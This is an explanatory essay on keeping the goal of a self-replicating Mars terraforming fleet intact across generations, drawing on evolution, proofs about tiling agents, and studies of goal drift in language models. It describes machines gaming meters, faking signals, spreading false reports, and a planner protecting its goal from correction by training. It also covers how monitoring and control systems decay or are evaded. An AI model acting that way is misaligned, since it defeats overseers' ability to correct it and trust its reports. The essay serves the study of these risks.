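In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly and pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Error correction keeps the digital text of the goals intact, but the AI systems must also really be trying to achieve them, and the institution they run must be powerful enough to defend itself against anyone who wants to change those goals.

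The Mars project needs only about 350 years, and at first it has no rivals. Over a million years, the hardware would be harder to preserve than the text. Machines that replaced themselves every 50 years would go through 20,000 generations. A loss of 0.3 per cent per generation, which is good enough for Mars, would reduce them to scrap within the first thousand. Preserving a goal for that long requires factories whose errors level off, as a cell's do. If the goal belongs to a planner, the fleet's owners would also have to preserve how the planner understands it, perhaps by storing a complete copy of the original planner and consulting it whenever later ones disagreed.

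## What happens when some copies neglect the task

An inherited fault is more dangerous if it helps a unit copy itself. If the fault doesn't affect copying, the units that have it remain about the same share of the fleet. If it makes them copy faster, their share rises with every generation. This is natural selection, and it can happen even if no machine has the goal of spreading. It requires that units differ, that their copies inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many copies they make.

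The economist Alfred Marshall applied this idea to machines around 1867. He imagined a robot with a brain of wheels and bands that could learn from experience and build others like itself. He reasoned that its descendants would vary slightly, that those best at supplying themselves with fuel would stay active longest, and that natural selection "would thus be in full operation" (quoted in Taylor and Dorin, 2018, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*).

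The NASA team described how one machine could ruin a self-replicating factory. If it began to concentrate on copying itself and neglected its other work, its descendants would do the same and might soon dominate. On Mars, the neglected work would be terraforming. Releasing oxygen uses energy and wears out equipment without benefiting the unit that does it. How far a line of such machines could spread depends on when it appears and how much time it saves by neglecting this work.

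### Neglect during the growth phase

No unit is terraforming yet during the growth phase, so failing to terraform gives a unit no advantage. But a unit could save time by leaving the terraforming equipment out of its copies. Suppose this equipment makes up an eighth of a unit's machinery, and one description loses the instructions for it. Every unit in that line then finishes a copy in ten and a half months instead of a year.

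If a variant takes T years to make a copy and ordinary units take one year, the ratio of variants to ordinary units grows each year by a factor of

2^(1/T − 1)

For a copying time of ten and a half months, the factor is about 1.10. A variant that appears in year 10, when the fleet has about 1,000 units, starts as 0.1 per cent of the fleet and ends as about 1 per cent. The table compares this variant with others, including one that copies itself in six months.

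| Year the variant appears | Share of the fleet at first | Final share, copying in 10.5 months | Final share, copying in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 1.6% |

If such variants end up as 1 per cent of the fleet, 180 million units would lack oxygen equipment, and the production phase would take about three years longer. To take over the fleet, a variant would have to appear almost at the start, when inspection is easiest, or copy itself far faster than its rivals. It seems unlikely to halve its copying time by dropping the terraforming equipment, since it needs most of its furnaces to make metal for its copies. Skipping quality checks might save more time, but the variant would then build worse machines and might lose its lead.

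### A unit that starts copying again

Neglecting the task gives a unit a much larger reproductive advantage in the production phase, because a unit that stops making oxygen can use its whole megawatt to copy itself while the units still making oxygen don't copy themselves at all.

Suppose one unit resumes copying itself every year when the production phase begins, and it and its descendants clear away neighbouring units to make room. If nothing opposes them, they would replace the whole fleet in about 34 years. By then Mars would have about 15 millibars of oxygen, a tenth of the target, and no unit would be producing more. If one unit in a million had missed the order to stop copying, 18,000 deviant units would exist at the start, and they would replace the fleet in only 20 years.

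Controllers who watched only the total output of oxygen would get little warning. After 20 years the line would have a million units, enough to fill a circle 51 kilometres in radius, but output would have fallen by less than 0.01 per cent. After 30 years output would be down by only 6 per cent, with four years left.

This is the worst case, because it assumes that every new copy can reach fresh ground. Crowding, which was a problem for the designers during growth, now helps them. If a deviant unit can replace only the unit next to it, the deviant patch grows only at its edge, which advances 100 metres, the width of one unit, each year. By the end of the production phase, the patch would have a radius of 33 kilometres and contain about 440,000 units, one in 41,000 of the fleet. The corridors that let the fleet grow quickly would therefore also let a deviant line spread quickly, which is a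 reason to close them once growth is over.

Some copying may continue in the production phase, because the fleet might have to replace worn-out units. If each unit lasts 50 years, the phase adds six or seven rounds of copying. A line that built more than its share of the replacements would come to make up more of the fleet without breaking any obvious rule.

### Relatives, cheats and favours

The NASA team also used sociobiology, the study of how evolution shapes social behaviour, to consider how machines might come to treat one another. Machines left alone for a long time would need to recognise which others belonged to their own system. A sensible rule would be to repair and supply any machine with a similar structure and dismantle any that differed greatly, including badly damaged copies from their own system.

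Following the biologist W. D. Hamilton, the team argued that this preference could arise even if no engineer had programmed it. If a machine happened to help others like itself and to ignore or dismantle the rest, its line would leave more copies. After some generations, every machine might behave this way without aiming to favour its own kind.

Deceit could arise in the same way. Once machines dismantle strangers, inspecting another machine up close is risky, so they might rely on signals of kinship instead. A machine that faked the signal would get free repairs, metal and energy, and could use what it saved to make more copies of itself. Machines that could detect the fake signal would then have an advantage over those that kept helping cheats.

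The units could end up cooperating rather than fighting. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that unrelated animals may come to help one another if they live long, stay in contact and depend on each other. Mars units would meet all three conditions, since each would have the same neighbours for up to 330 years. They would also need to record which neighbours had helped them, or some could accept help without ever returning it.

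Selection can lead machines to multiply even if they don't plan, just as reasoning can lead a planner to multiply. *The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts external selection for whatever keeps the machines in existence with a planner's internal optimisation for explicit goals.

But selection is slow unless the advantage is large. A variant that copies in ten and a half months would need 70 years of uninterrupted growth to go from 0.1 per cent of the fleet to half. Each stage of the NASA story, from favouring relatives to faking kinship to detecting the fakes, needs a new heritable change and time for it to spread. The Mars growth phase has at most 34 generations, which is probably too few for even the first stage. The story is more plausible for a fleet that keeps copying itself for thousands of generations.

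### Programs and microbes that shed functions

Selection produced cheats in Tierra, where self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. The biologist Thomas Ray started it with a program of 80 instructions and had the computer introduce random errors. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the routine for copying and used the routines of neighbouring programs instead. They could reproduce faster because they had less to copy, but some of their hosts eventually evolved resistance.

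Ray reported that evolution could make the programs' methods 5.75 times as efficient in a few hours. Some programs evolved to do more work on each pass through a loop and so make fewer passes, a trick human programmers also use.

Tierra shows that selection can remove even an essential function if neighbours supply it. On Mars, the equivalent of a parasite would be a unit without a furnace that took metal from a neighbouring unit. But Ray added errors deliberately, and his programs had no purpose except to copy themselves. Any program could also read and run its neighbours' instructions, whereas a Mars unit could stop other units from using its furnace.

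Engineered microbes are a closer parallel because they are designed to do a task. *Synthetic circuit designs for Earth terraformation* (Solé, Montañez and Duran-Nebreda, 2015) proposes releasing microbes that would multiply by themselves and repair damaged ecosystems, for example by helping dry soil hold water. An engineer would make such a microbe by adding genes to a wild strain. If the added function slows the microbe's growth, mutants that lose it will grow faster, and the population will revert to the wild type.

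Solé and colleagues give no measured rates of loss, but a calculation shows why microbes are at greater risk than the Mars fleet. Suppose that losing the function lets a microbe divide 5 per cent faster. A mutant that starts as one in a million becomes the majority after about 400 divisions, or eight days at one division every half hour. On Mars, the same advantage would only triple a variant's share over the whole growth phase.

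One proposed remedy is to make a microbe's survival depend on its work. In one design, a soil microbe releases a substance that holds water, which helps nearby plants grow, and the plants improve conditions for the microbe. In another, called "function and die", the microbe lives on the waste it is supposed to break down, or in the concrete crack it is supposed to fill, and dies out when the job is finished.

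The Mars designers could use the first idea by giving each unit power only in proportion to the oxygen it releases. A unit that stopped terraforming would then lose the energy it needed to copy itself. The meter would be the weak point, because a unit whose meter read too high would get power for oxygen it had never made. The designers could have neighbouring units take the measurements, but a unit would then gain from any fault of its own that made their readings too high.

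### Mutants that eat the fleet

A deviant line could also use other units as raw material. A finished unit contains 100 tons of refined metal and working parts, which makes it a much better source of material than Martian soil. In 2005 the scientists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant predators of this kind might limit the spread of interstellar probes.

Wiley replied that predators could not catch most of an expanding fleet, because the original probes travel outwards at full speed and the predators also have to stop to copy themselves. Predators that appeared on one side of the fleet could block the region beyond them, creating what he calls a "predator shadow", but they would never overtake the probes heading the other way. He conceded that in a finite space, perfectly lethal predators would eventually destroy defenceless prey. Mars is a finite space, and by the production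 phase the units there stand side by side with no room to escape.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated the idea on a network of 500 stars. He used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use to describe how predators and prey affect each other's numbers. Leaving out travel between stars, they are

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = cPR − mP

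R is the number of ordinary probes at a star, and P is the number of predators. Ordinary probes copy themselves at rate b until they approach K, the number the star's resources can support. Predators destroy ordinary probes at a rate set by d, turn them into more predators at a rate set by c, and break down at rate m.

The two populations often rose and fell in cycles of about nine million years, and in the simplest cases they became steady. Ordinary probes survived in large numbers even when Forgan let growth rates or resources differ from star to star. With his main settings, the equations balance at about 1,000 ordinary probes per star, out of a possible 20,000, which gives half a million across the network. He therefore concluded that predators do not explain why nobody has seen such probes.

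The same result on Mars would leave the fleet at 5 per cent of its strength, and it would then take 6,600 years to make the oxygen. Forgan's ordinary probes also survive only because they keep copying themselves. The Mars units are ordered to stop copying in the production phase, which prevents overgrowth but also prevents the fleet from recovering. If b is zero and the other settings stay the same, the predators starve only after they have eaten all but a few dozen of the 18 billion units.

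In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong changed one of Forgan's assumptions. Forgan's predators live entirely on other probes, but a mutant could probably still use ordinary raw materials. It would not starve when its prey became scarce, so it could hunt the original probes to extinction. In their example, a single mutation is enough to cause this, even though the mutants multiply more slowly than the originals on raw materials alone.

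They advise designers not to make a probe shut down automatically when it can no longer recognise its relatives, because linking recognition to feeding might produce mutants that eat only the original probes. Such predators would hold down the total number of probes, whereas mutants that eat everything would keep spreading across the galaxy. This advice is reasonable if the goal is to have as many probes as possible, of any kind, but a project to terraform Mars would fail completely if the planet filled with mutants that make no oxygen.

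These models assume a predator exists and do not estimate how likely one is to appear. A random change of a few digits would hardly ever give a machine the ability to capture and dismantle another. But the designers might have given units that ability so that they could recycle dead neighbours. A unit could then become a predator through a fault that merely stopped it from telling dead neighbours from working ones.

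### Project Moonbeam

Project Moonbeam, a thought experiment from 2025, considers what selection might do to a machine colony with no end date. The reader has to assess a plan to send self-replicating robots to the Moon to build solar panels and beam energy to Earth. After the first delivery, the colony must supply all its own materials, energy and software. People on Earth can tell it how much energy to send and where, and it must ask permission before expanding to the asteroids. The reader is to imagine that they will live indefinitely and will suffer if the colony ever abandons its mission.

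Robots that can adapt to new conditions will sometimes learn the wrong things, and their copies may inherit the errors. The thought experiment describes three ways this drift could go:

- The colony drifts around its mission, and larger departures meet stronger correction.
- It drifts at random until it reaches an unstable state and collapses.
- It drifts towards whatever helps it survive and grow, and eventually stops giving its energy away.

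Suppose each copying shifts a learned setting by about 1 per cent in a random direction. Without correction, the typical error after n copyings is √n per cent, which is about 6 per cent after the 34 copyings on Mars and 100 per cent after 10,000. If each new unit removes half of the error it inherits, the typical error levels off at about 1.2 per cent. Mars could perhaps tolerate some random drift, but the lunar colony needs correction. In the third case the errors also stop being random, because units whose errors help them multiply leave more copies.

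Project Moonbeam raises three problems with the obvious remedy, a control system that monitors the colony and enforces limits. First, the machines it controls will repair and replace its parts, so its accuracy or authority may decay. Second, it is smaller than the colony and may miss gradual changes. Third, any behaviour it fails to detect will tend to last, even if no machine is trying to resist control. If the control system adapts to keep up with the colony, it is no longer a fixed standard.

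The theory behind the story is *substrate-needs convergence*, which the writer Forrest Landry developed. The substrate is the physical material that a machine is made of, and the theory holds that machines will change to suit its needs. Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps. It concerns a superintelligent AI that maintains itself, which Petillo treats as a population of parts. In shortened form, it runs:

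1. No system can foresee all the effects of its own repairs, upgrades and copying.
2. Some of these effects will make parts of the system more inclined to grow than it intended.
3. Selection will favour those parts over parts that serve the original goal.
4. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
5. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions, and machines have the advantage, so the machines will eventually destroy all life on Earth.

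Petillo says the argument is plausible enough to deserve attention, but does not say whether it is correct. The introduction to the series, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, presents the theory's conclusion that the only way to be safe from artificial general intelligence is not to build it. The first four steps would be enough to ruin the Mars project.

### Time, exact copies and watchful neighbours

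The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, but Petillo's essay omits that step's proof. One reader objected that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups, so that small errors cancel out instead of building up. A defender of the theory answered with the example of the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, after two fatal crashes had already led to tighter controls. Several small lapses had combined in a way nobody was looking for. This is good evidence that control sometimes fails, but selection requires a fault that passes to copies and helps them multiply, and other aircraft do not inherit a missing bolt.

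It also needs time, and another reader suspected that the argument works only if the machines have forever, since anything possible will happen eventually. Petillo replied that it does not assume infinite time, but the essay gives no rate for the change. The rate can be estimated for the Mars growth phase, and it is too slow for a small advantage to matter unless the variant appears very early. In the production phase, a deviant unit competes with units that are not copying themselves, so a few decades might be enough.

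Exact copying would remove the variation that selection depends on. This objection came up in the discussion of Linda Linsefors's *Projects I would like to see possibly at AI Safety Camp* (2023), which proposed research into whether error correction could prevent substrate-needs convergence. A commenter pointed out that error-correcting codes can make copying errors as rare as engineers like. Linsefors agreed this was the central question, but said errors also include randomness from a machine's surroundings. A defender of the theory added that machines change when they learn, when their hardware wears and when they use an old ability in a new way.

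These changes differ in how easily they pass to copies. A worn sensor might make one Mars unit attack its neighbours, but its copies would normally get working sensors. A new use for an old ability can be dangerous even if copies don't inherit it, because every unit has the same ability and might misuse it in the same conditions. That would be a design mistake, which better copying would not fix. What a unit learns can pass directly to its copies if the designers allow it, so learning is the most likely source of variation that selection could act on.

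Units could also police one another. Freitas and Merkle mention a natural example, the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena*, which can recognise foreign genes in its chromosomes and delete them. Such policing is usually compared to the immune system's defence against cancer. Linsefors thought that a single AI system would need a perfect defence of this kind to avoid being eaten by its own parts.

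On Mars, the defence would not have to be perfect. Suppose neighbours catch a deviant unit with probability q each year, before it finishes its copy, and every deviant they miss makes one copy. The number of deviants then changes each year by a factor of

2(1 − q)

A line of deviant units shrinks if neighbours catch more than half of them each year. If they catch 90 per cent, the line's numbers fall by four-fifths annually. Even if they catch only 40 per cent, a line that starts with one unit has a two-in-three chance of dying out by chance. False alarms would do little harm. If neighbours wrongly dismantled one healthy unit in a million each year, the fleet would lose about six million units, or 0.03 per cent, in 330 years.

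This arrangement solves two of Project Moonbeam's problems fairly well. Every unit belongs to the control system, so the system is as large as the fleet. Units still build one another's policing equipment, but encrypting the whole description would protect the policing instructions too. Without that protection, a unit could save time by neglecting policing too.

The calculation works for deviants that the neighbours can recognise, but q is zero for any kind that they always mistake for normal units. Policing makes such a kind less likely to evolve from a cruder one, because it keeps the number of deviants small. It cannot rule out a kind that escapes notice from the start. Neighbours might also mistake normal units for deviants. If only half the fleet received an upgrade, each half might identify the other as deviant and start dismantling it.

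The case for inevitable drift is therefore weak for a Mars fleet that runs on fixed programs or simple regulators. Its units copy themselves for a few decades, inherit almost no errors and can monitor their neighbours. The case is stronger for the lunar colony, which has to keep learning and replacing itself for as long as it exists. In either system, designers could stop learned neglect from spreading by letting units pass on only the seed's original instructions. Each generation would then have to relearn useful skills, which would be a small burden for the Mars fleet but might be too much for a colony that always has to adapt.

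## When machines design their own successors

Letting units pass on only the seed's original instructions keeps learned habits out of the fleet, but it also fixes every machine's design, whatever the local ground is like. The NASA team expected offspring on new ground to differ from their parents, with more of some submachines and fewer of others, and expected the stored program to grow with each generation. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, consider this kind of adaptation the main challenge for the AI of a self-replicating probe. Heating loose soil until the grains fuse works in many places but may give weaker parts, while each pure metal or alloy needs its own process.

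More advanced probes would write descriptions of machines as well as follow them. Given a requirement such as an airtight container, such a probe would survey the available materials, draft designs, and test them in simulations or with small prototypes before building the full version. A Mars unit at the edge of the polar ice could use this method to give its offspring a different furnace. Checksums and encryption can't protect the goal when the parent changes the description on purpose, so whether the goal survives depends on what the parent writes.

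### Why a planner would keep its goal

Suppose a planner's goal is 150 millibars of oxygen on Mars, and it is choosing between two designs for its next copy. The first has the same goal. The second has a better furnace, but its goal is to refine as much metal as possible. The planner predicts what each would do and judges the results by its current goal. The second design would add little oxygen, so the planner builds the first, perhaps with the second one's furnace.

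The same reasoning applies when a planner rewrites its own program. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a machine that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, makes it want to burn them. Judged by its original goal, this change is worse than a breakdown, because the machine now works against that goal. He adds that a planner has reason to state its goal explicitly, because its future versions will also modify themselves and could easily damage a goal buried in an algorithm.

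In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an agent's tendency to protect its final goals from change *goal-content integrity*. He considers it more fundamental than survival, since a machine that can duplicate itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. The tendency applies only to final goals, because a planner drops instrumental goals when they stop being useful.

The argument works only if the planner judges the future by its present goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2016 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved that self-modification is harmless for such agents. An agent that cares only how satisfied its future self will be has a reason to adopt an easier goal, such as leaving Mars as it is. An agent that doesn't realise its goal can change may lose it through indifference.

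The wording of the goal matters too. Omohundro's chess robot keeps a count of the games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the number without playing. A Mars planner whose goal is a gauge reading of 150 could likewise preserve its goal perfectly by building offspring with the gauge stuck at 150.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions to the rule that a machine will preserve its goals. A unit might give its offspring a desire to punish metal thieves, even when doing so uses more resources than it recovers, because neighbours who knew about the desire would be less likely to steal. A planner might also delete part of a long goal to save memory if it expected never to need that part. During the growth phase, it could wrongly decide that some detail of "habitable" would never matter. And when its model of the world changes, it may have to restate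 its goal in new terms.

This reasoning applies even if the goal is a bad one. Suppose the designers typed 1,500 millibars of oxygen instead of 150. The fleet would need about 3,300 years to make that much, and breathing it would damage people's lungs. A successor that stopped at 150 would make only a tenth of the oxygen the goal required, so the planner would reject it just as it would reject the metal refiner. The planner might know that the designers had meant 150, but that would make no difference unless its goal referred to their intentions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines goals that would make a planner accept corrections and build only successors that also accept them, but the designers would have to install such a goal before the seed left.

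### Goals and the rules around them

In Omohundro's account, the machine itself defends its goal against change. The NASA team seems to have held nearly the opposite view. It thought that a machine able to survive and reproduce on unfamiliar ground would probably have to reprogram itself to some extent, and might then "program around" any rule of conduct, including Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being.

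The two views are easier to reconcile if the rules are separate from the goal. Omohundro considers a machine with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code. It could build another machine to run the new code, or add a layer of software and change only that. He thinks an intelligent machine would treat any such barrier as a problem to solve. A Mars planner under time pressure might obey a rule against altering its copying program, yet serve its goal by designing a new kind of machine without that rule. Designers who want to limit the fleet's size should therefore make the limit part of the planner's goal.

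The disagreement is harder to resolve for machines with several learned motives. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. A unit that preferred crater A to B, B to C and C to A would waste energy driving in circles. But the machine could become consistent in more than one way. If 35 years of growth left a unit wanting both to copy itself and to make oxygen, it could resolve the conflict by giving up the oxygen goal. The NASA team's worry is therefore reasonable for a machine whose motives come partly from experience.

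### Proving that a successor is safe

A planner that wants to preserve its goal also has to know which successors share that goal. The strictest policy is to build only machines that it can prove safe. A safe Mars unit might be one that never raises the oxygen above 150 millibars and never builds a unit that would. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this policy in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent *tiles* if it approves successors like itself, which approve successors like themselves, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most straightforward kind of agent cannot tile.

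Suppose the parent reasons with T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. Its offspring will also use T. The parent cannot check the offspring's future designs one by one, because the offspring will invent them on ground that neither machine has seen. It has to approve them all in advance:

1. The offspring will build a machine X only if T proves that X is safe.
2. If T proves that X is safe, then X is safe.
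3. Therefore everything the offspring builds will be safe.

The parent can't prove the second step. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, has the form

□(□A → A) → □A

where □ means "T proves", as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains. In words, if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A itself. The parent can therefore establish the second step only for machines whose safety T can already prove without it.

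The proof uses a self-referring sentence. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then this furnace is safe". Suppose that T also proves the second step for this furnace. T can then prove that the furnace is safe, as follows. If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, and from these two results it proves that the furnace is safe. By the second step, the furnace is then safe. So if T proves L, the furnace is safe. That is what L states, so T has now proved L, and it follows that the furnace is safe. Nothing in this argument depends on how the furnace works, so a machine that trusted all its own proofs in this way could prove that a furnace is safe even if it explodes.

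Allowing only short proofs does not remove the difficulty, since the same paper proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a strange consequence for a machine that builds an assistant that reasons exactly as it does. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine can't act on the report. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows in advance that the check will succeed. A machine on Mars could do this for a single furnace, though slowly, but it couldn't do it for all the furnaces that later generations will design, because those proofs don't exist yet.

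Building a successor may be quite possible, but approving one is difficult. Hein and Baxter cite the logician John Myhill's proof that there can be a series of machines in which each builds another that can prove more theorems than it can. But by Löb's theorem, the parent cannot prove in general that whatever such a successor proves is true.

### Thirty-four steps down

A parent can approve successors that reason more weakly than it does. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each higher system add the assumption that the one below it is reliable:

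Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ + "whatever Tₖ proves is true"

A unit that uses T₁ can prove the second step for T₀, so it can approve offspring that use T₀. On Mars, no unit is more than 34 generations from the seed, so the seed can use T₃₄, its direct copies can use T₃₃, and so on down to T₀ for the last unit in the longest line. The seed keeps using T₃₄ no matter how many copies it makes. With simple doubling, the average unit is 17 generations from the seed and uses T₁₇.

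This loss would matter little to the fleet, because ordinary arithmetic is enough for practically any engineering calculation. A unit at the lowest level could still run a furnace, but it could not approve another designer. The designers could also start the seed at a higher level, since the level is only a number in the description. Replacing worn-out units during the production phase would take six or seven more levels. A seed that started at level one million would have more than enough even if every unit redesigned itself daily for 330 years, which would use only about 120,000 levels.

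A fleet with no end date would eventually run out of numbers, whatever number it started with. Its designers could give the seed a stronger system that trusts all the numbered ones, but the seed's first copy would then need a particular number, and the numbers would count down from there. Adding still higher systems only postpones the choice of a number.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, showed that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can first prove certain convenient facts about their environment. Such facts would be hard to prove on a planet with dust storms and unmapped ground.

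The designers could also change the standard for acting, so that a unit may build a furnace when it knows that T proves the furnace safe, even if the unit cannot conclude that the furnace is safe. Weaver notes that this would solve the problem of the assistant but not every similar problem. A unit might prove that, for every year n, T can prove the pressure will stay within limits in year n, and still be unable to prove that the pressure will always stay within limits. The Mars fleet could get round this with 330 separate proofs, one for each year of production, but a fleet that ran for ever could not, because it would need infinitely many.

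Weaver's own solution calls a statement *assertible* if it has a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and the designers could let a machine act on assertible statements. The system still has no general rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true, so the designers have to supply that confidence themselves. This seems reasonable, since they must already trust the axioms they gave the seed. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the usual rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief. In *Working through a small tiling result*, the parent proves that safety proofs will exist in future instead of proving safety directly, though this method will be brittle, according to the post.

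Even a successful proof covers only a mathematical model of the machine. A unit could prove that its offspring will close a valve at 150 millibars, but dust could still jam the valve.

### Trusting a successor without proof

Engineers rarely wait for proof that a design will work, and a planner that reasons with probabilities would not need proof that its successor's reasoning is sound. It might think the reasoning is 99.99 per cent likely to be sound and build the successor because the expected result is good. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say an agent trusts its successor if it would not prefer to modify the successor when given the chance.

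Their first result concerns an agent that chooses in advance what it will do in every possible situation. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could include the same behaviour in its original plan. The proof assumes that outcomes depend on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying, because an agent that has already decided everything has no need to trust its later self. A Mars unit also could not plan for every possible situation.

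Their second result concerns an agent that makes each decision as it arises. They have to assume that its decisions will fit together, and they give an example where this assumption could fail. Someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it chose green the first time, it does better to press red. Two Mars units designing connectors for each other could similarly settle on the worse design because each expected the other to use it. Demski and colleagues concede that by ruling out such cases they come close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain, and they call their results "mathematical sketches".

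Earlier work had provided other tools. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for researchers to work on the problem, *reflective oracles* let agents form probabilities about one another, but only by predicting the output of any computation, which real machines can't do. *Logical induction*, which gives probabilities to mathematical statements that a machine has not had time to settle, is more realistic but had produced only a limited tiling result.

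Reasoning with probabilities also lets small risks accumulate. Suppose each redesign has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the goal. The average Mars unit, 17 redesigns from the seed, then has about a 1.7 per cent chance of having the wrong goal, so about 300 million units across the fleet would have it. To bring the expected number below one, designers would need a risk below about one in 300 billion per redesign. No constant risk is low enough for a fleet that never stops redesigning itself. At one in a thousand, fewer than one line in 20,000 would still have the original goal after 10,000 generations. The risk per redesign would have to keep falling fast enough for the total risk to stay small.

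In practice, developers estimate such risks by testing. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, found that builders of self-improving AI systems had replaced formal proof with statistical estimates and benchmark tests. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, studied coding agents that edit their own code and found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. Likewise, a Mars unit could make oxygen very well but design poor successors. To find out, its designers would have to test several generations in a row, and each would take a year.

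*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) identifies another weakness of testing. Even if a system's goal never changes, its true performance can fall while it keeps meeting the measure its builders use as a stand-in for that performance. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a safety property will survive the next self-modification.

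Both difficulties are easier to manage if designers restrict the changes a machine can make. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends a finite set of proposals and a bounded method of evaluating them. On Mars, each parent might choose from 20 furnaces the designers already tested on Earth. The fleet would adapt less well to unexpected ground, but no unit would have to judge a new design.

### How learned goals pass between AI systems

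These theories treat a goal as something a machine can state and compare. Language models learn much of their behaviour from examples, and researchers have found several ways for that behaviour to spread or change. None of their experiments involved machines that build physical copies of themselves, so the results are evidence only about a fleet whose planners learn.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told one language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and used them to train a second copy of the original model. Training on these numbers alone raised how often the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12 per cent of the time to more than 60 per cent. In another trial, the first model had learned harmful attitudes, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A copy trained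 on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. The team also proved that if two models start out identical, a small enough step of training the second on any output from the first moves the second towards the first.

This is a real concern for the Mars units because they would all have the same origin. Designers might want parents to pass on furnace settings while the goal stays fixed. That would be risky if the settings became training data for the offspring's planner, because other traits could be passed on with them. Entering the settings as plain numbers in a regulator would be safe. The experiments do not establish that a trait would get stronger over 34 generations, and it might well fade.

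A single agent's goal can also drift while it works. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then pressured them to pursue another. All the agents drifted to some extent. The best, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. A Mars unit that processed that much every day would process 12 billion tokens in the production phase, so the result is only weak evidence of whether a goal would last that long.

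*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in the same simulation. They mostly resisted the pressure, but many drifted when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A new Mars unit might pick up its parent's drift from a logbook in the same way. Starting each unit with the original instructions and an empty log would prevent this, unless the drift had changed the model itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Sahoo and colleagues in which alignment-related outcomes shifted over a limited series of updates. An empty log would not undo such changes.

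A learning planner might also try to protect its goal from training. If it understood that its actions would shape later versions of itself, it could choose the actions most likely to preserve its current goal. It might do this because it believed its designers wanted that goal, but the same reasoning would lead it to protect a mistyped oxygen target.

Behaviour could also spread between existing units. For example, one learning unit might start reporting oxygen it never made, and its neighbours might copy it after observing that the false reports work.

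A habit like this can spread without units copying themselves. In a tightly packed fleet, a deviant line that grows by replacing its neighbours advances 100 metres a year. A habit that passed from one unit to the next each day would travel more than 36 kilometres a year, and faster still if distant units could read one another's reports. It could therefore spread widely even during the production phase, when all the units are supposed to have stopped copying themselves. But it could affect only units that learn from one another, not those running a fixed program.

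This is also a problem for having neighbours inspect one another, since units that can learn might pick up the cheating they were supposed to catch. Designers could instead use fixed programs for the inspections, which would measure a neighbour's oxygen output without learning its methods.

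## Decisions the designers must leave to the fleet

A fixed program can measure a neighbour's oxygen output, but it can't handle a situation its designers didn't foresee. A unit facing one could ask Earth what to do, but even an instant reply would arrive 6 to 44 minutes after the question was sent, depending on the planets' positions. For about two weeks every 26 months, the sun is almost directly between Earth and Mars, and controllers stop sending commands because the sun could garble them.

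A project that lasts 350 years can tolerate delays like these. The number of questions is a bigger problem. If each of the 18 billion units asks one question a year, about 570 arrive every second. A person who works 2,000 hours a year and spends ten minutes on each question can answer 12,000 a year, so the fleet would need a staff of 1.5 million. If each unit asked one question a day, it would need about 550 million people.

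Many units would send the same question, and one broadcast answer could serve them all. Computers on Earth could also easily answer 570 questions a second. But people would still not be making the decisions, and those computers would have less information about the local ground than the units have.

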